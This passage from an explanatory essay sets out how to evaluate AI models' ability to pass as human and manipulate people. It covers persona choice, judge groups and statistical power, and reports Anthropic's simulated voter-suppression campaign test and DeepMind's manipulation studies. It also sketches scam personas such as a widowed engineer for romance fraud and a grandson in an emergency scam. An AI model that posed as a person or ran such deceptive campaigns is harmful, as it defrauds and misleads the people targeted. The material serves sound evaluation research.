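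The studies also show that results from one population may not carry over to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model was least effective on health, but the health control group had read unusually persuasive cards presented as focus-group reviews. A model looks weaker next to a stronger alternative, so the choice of control affects this result just as the choice of comparison humans affects a pass rate.

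Google DeepMind uses these results in its safety rules. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names harmful manipulation as one of four main risk areas, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a capability level for it. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the level as exploratory and says that it concerns systematic changes to beliefs and behaviour that could lead to severe harm. King presents the company's released test materials as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but it is safer to rely on King's own warning that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

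Anthropic's test is closer to the use of fake people. The model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, where it can create accounts and has to cope with bans. In one scenario it tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between groups. Harder versions require more personas, more platforms and a longer campaign. In the hardest version, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, compared with 23.5 and 26 for the earlier Opus 5.

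Those scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation, which requires a model to run deceptive operations almost unaided and to exploit people's trust. But Anthropic calls the result inconclusive, partly because the model scored near the top of the scale and partly because the targets were other copies of Claude instead of people. This is reasonable, since the test shows that the model can manage many personas at once but doesn't show whether people would believe in them.

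Other work measures only how often models try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 several leading models nearly always tried to persuade when asked to argue for controversial or conspiratorial views.

Hackenburg and colleagues, whose team included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested persuasion on people in large experiments. In those experiments, which Akbulut and colleagues cite, the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or how far it tailored its message to the listener. Tailoring is different from giving the model a persona, so the result doesn't predict how much a persona would help.

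None of these tests measures pass rates for different personas and groups of judges. DeepMind recruited participants from different countries but gave the model no human persona to play. Anthropic had the model play many people but didn't test any of them on human judges. A natural next step would be to have a model play many people and test each one on judges from different countries.

### From likely misuse to a table of results

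Testers should start with the people whom a criminal or propagandist would want to imitate. These might include a widowed engineer working abroad for romance fraud, a disappointed local voter for a political campaign, and the grandson of the person judging for an emergency scam. The introverted 19-year-old suits a game between strangers on the internet, but few people would send that character money. The judges should be the likely targets, which means older adults for some frauds, and friends and relatives of the person imitated for impersonation.

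Testers should next search for strong versions of each persona. Several people should write prompts independently, because one writer may have a mistaken idea of how, for example, a retired engineer chats. If the model refuses or drops the role, the testers should try a helpful-only version and record the refusals separately. They should also fine-tune the model if an attacker plausibly could. A small group of judges can then choose the best candidate. After that, the testers should keep the prompt and model version unchanged and test them on judges who took no part in the search.

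The humans compared with the model should fit the persona's description, have a reason to be convincing, and get about as much time as the model. Some of them should also receive the persona prompt. People who fit some personas, such as a widowed engineer abroad, are hard to recruit, so the match will often be imperfect, and testers should report how the two sides differ.

A weak system such as ELIZA is a useful but crude check on whether judges are paying attention. In the 2025 test, Prolific workers identified ELIZA significantly more often than chance but did not do so with GPT-4.5 without a persona. Judges who notice a 1960s program may still miss a subtler difference, or there may be too few games to show that they noticed it. A second check could use the model being tested with a small, deliberate fault, such as replies twice as long as they should be.

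The result should be a table with a row for each persona and a column for each group of judges. This is how much of such a table the five-minute tests of GPT-4.5 fill in, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| GPT-4.5's instructions | Students | Prolific workers | Adults over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seem human, no persona | 28% of 65 games (18–40%) | 42% of 76 games (32–53%) | Not tested |
| Introverted 19-year-old | 69% of 107 games (60–77%) | 76% of 147 games (68–82%) | Not tested |
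| Widowed engineer | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Jones and Bergen changed the judges and the comparison humans together. A fuller test would also vary them separately, with students judging some games in which the human is a Prolific worker, and Prolific workers judging some in which the human is a student.

### Why the winner needs a second test

The best score from a search is usually too high. Suppose that testers try five personas in 100 games each, and that every persona has a true win rate of 50%. Luck will push some scores up and others down, and the testers will keep the luckiest. The expected best score is roughly

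p + k × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true rate, n is the number of games for each persona, and k is the average size of the largest of several random draws from a standard bell curve. For five draws, k is about 1.16. The square root comes to 5 percentage points, so the best persona will score about 56% on average although it is no better than the rest. There is also a 13% chance that at least one of the five will score 60% or more.

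Testing more combinations of prompts and models increases this bias. Jones and Bergen chose their persona after trying five prompts and seven models. If a team tested all 35 combinations in 100 games each and every one had a true rate of 50%, the best would score about 61%. The bias is smaller when one persona is much better than the others, because it would usually win without luck, but the testers can't know in advance whether this is the case. Either way, testing the chosen persona in a fresh set of games removes the bias, provided the testers report the new score without averaging it with the old one.

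The problem returns if readers pick out the highest cell in the final table. With 12 cells of 190 games each and a true rate of 50% in every one, the highest cell would still reach about 56% on average. Testers should say beforehand which cells they care about most, or correct for the number of comparisons.

### How many games?

The number of games needed depends heavily on how small a difference matters. These figures are for a three-party test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50%, using the usual 5% significance level:

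| True win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 65% | About 85 |
| 73% | About 35 |

It takes few games to show that a model is as convincing as GPT-4.5 with its persona. Win rates closer to 50% need far more games than most published tests have had. Comparing groups of judges takes even more. Distinguishing a win rate of 60% in one group from 50% in another takes nearly 390 games in each group. In a two-party test, the human pass rate is also an estimate, so distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 chats with the model and as many with people.

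These calculations treat every game as independent. If each judge plays several games, the results of those games tend to be similar, because a perceptive judge will do well in most of them. The required number of games then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of games per judge and ρ is the correlation between the results of one judge's games. With eight games per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so the required number rises from 780 to about 1,330.

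### When judges seem unable to tell

A small test will often miss a real difference between a model and a human. Many researchers still conclude that people can't tell the two apart because they found no significant difference, but Wellyanto and colleagues rightly refuse to conclude from 20 rounds that their AI imitator was indistinguishable from the real author.

Jones and Bergen acknowledged this problem in 2023, noting that a critic can always dismiss a finding of no difference by saying that the researchers didn't look hard enough. They suggested a stricter standard, under which the machine must do significantly better than people. In the 2025 test, they also halved the p-values for the two models with the persona, which made it harder for either to pass merely because the test had missed a difference.

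Even so, Llama passed among students with 49 wins in 108 games. The corrected p-value was 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% interval for its win rate was 36% to 55%, so the result is compatible with judges being able to pick out the human nearly two-thirds of the time.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The testers first decide how large a difference counts as negligible, for example 5 percentage points either side of 50%. They then have to show that the win rate is significantly above 45% and significantly below 55%, which they do by checking that its 90% interval lies entirely between those limits. If the true rate is exactly 50%, the test needs about 860 games for an 80% chance of success, or about 215 with a margin of 10 points. Llama's result among students would fail even with the 10-point margin, because its 90% interval runs from 38% to 53%.

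GPT-4.5 with the persona would fail too, because judges chose it as the human too often. Someone worried about fraud would hardly count this against the model, and would find a one-sided version of the test more useful. That version requires only that the win rate is no more than 5 percentage points below 50%, and it needs about 620 games if the true rate is 50%.

Researchers can't decide from statistics alone what margin is negligible, because that depends on how the judgements will be used. If a model's win rate is 45%, judges are right 55% of the time, a d′ of about 0.18. That accuracy would be little help to one person reading a suspicious message, but it might be valuable to a platform that could pool many such judgements.

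An average win rate near 50% may also hide large differences between judges. If half of them always recognised the model and the other half always took it for the human, the win rate would be exactly 50%, even though every judge had noticed a difference. In the 2025 test, each judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, so the results can't show whether some people would have recognised it every time. Testers could find out by having at least some judges play many games without telling them whether their guesses were right.

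### Money, consent and harm

Tests of this size are affordable for a large developer. Prolific workers in the three-party test received $13.75 each for eight rounds. If all 169 recruits received the full amount, the 576 usable games cost about $4 each, excluding the platform's fees and the researchers' time. At that price, 780 games would cost a little over $3,000. Testing four personas with three groups of judges would cost about $9,000 with 190 games for each combination, or $38,000 with 780. Older adults would probably cost more to recruit than existing Prolific workers.

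Imitations of particular people are much harder to test in large numbers, because a bigger budget can't increase the number of friends available to judge each one. If each volunteer had 20 friends who would each judge two games, 780 games would require about 20 volunteers, and each would have to hand over years of private messages. Wellyanto's archive alone contained messages involving 2,949 other people who had not explicitly agreed to their use. The lead author removed names and sensitive conversations, and the team destroyed the processed messages when the study ended. This protected those people's privacy, but with the messages destroyed and the model withdrawn, nobody can run the same test again.

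In an ordinary three-party test, the judges know that one partner is a machine, so the test involves little deception. A test of whether people become suspicious unprompted has to hide the machine's presence. Wellyanto and colleagues did this with an ethics board's approval. At the end of the session, they asked the 20 participants whether any player might have been an AI, and six said they had suspected it. The researchers then told participants the truth. They acknowledge that the question may have prompted some of these answers. In contrast, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView without seeking users' consent at all.

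Fraud is also hard to measure because researchers can't let participants suffer the harm they want to study. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, funds and supplements in their experiments, let participants risk only a small bonus, and afterwards explained everything in a video followed by a compulsory quiz. A similar test could have two models ask for part of the bonus, one undisclosed and one openly artificial, and return the money later. Comparing the amounts given would show whether passing as human helps a model gain money, though people may part with a bonus more easily than with their savings. Posing as a person could do some of the most damage in romance and companionship, which Akbulut and colleagues leave to future research.

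Testers must also decide whether to publish a persona that works. Jones and Bergen printed theirs in full, which lets others repeat the experiment. Publishing is harder to justify for a carefully tested script in which a grandson asks for bail money, because scammers could use it. Testers could instead publish the results and share the script only with other researchers.

### Can models replace the judges?

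Model judges would make the search for personas faster and cheaper, but they are not yet reliable enough to replace people in the final test. In Rathi's experiment, GPT-4 as a judge called the best GPT-4 player human far more often than it called real people human. Simulated participants can also change how the model being tested behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic conversations than in real ones, probably because simulated people respond differently.

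A more accurate judge wouldn't necessarily improve the test, which is meant to predict what people will believe. A model that recognised every machine would be useless as a stand-in for a lonely pensioner, because it wouldn't make the same mistakes as the pensioner.

Software can learn to partly predict such mistakes, as the program that Jakesch and colleagues used to select convincing profiles did. To save money, testers could use a similar program to screen hundreds of personas, then give the most promising ones to human judges. They should also give the judges a few personas that the program rejected. If people find those just as convincing, the program is rejecting personas it should keep.

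Models are already useful for narrower tasks if researchers check their work. Akbulut and colleagues had a model count manipulative tactics after comparing its answers with human ratings of 499 responses. They used those counts only for conversations about public policy, because they had not checked the model's accuracy on finance or health. A model that predicts human verdicts should likewise be checked on each group of people it is used to predict, since a model that predicts students' mistakes may not predict older people's.
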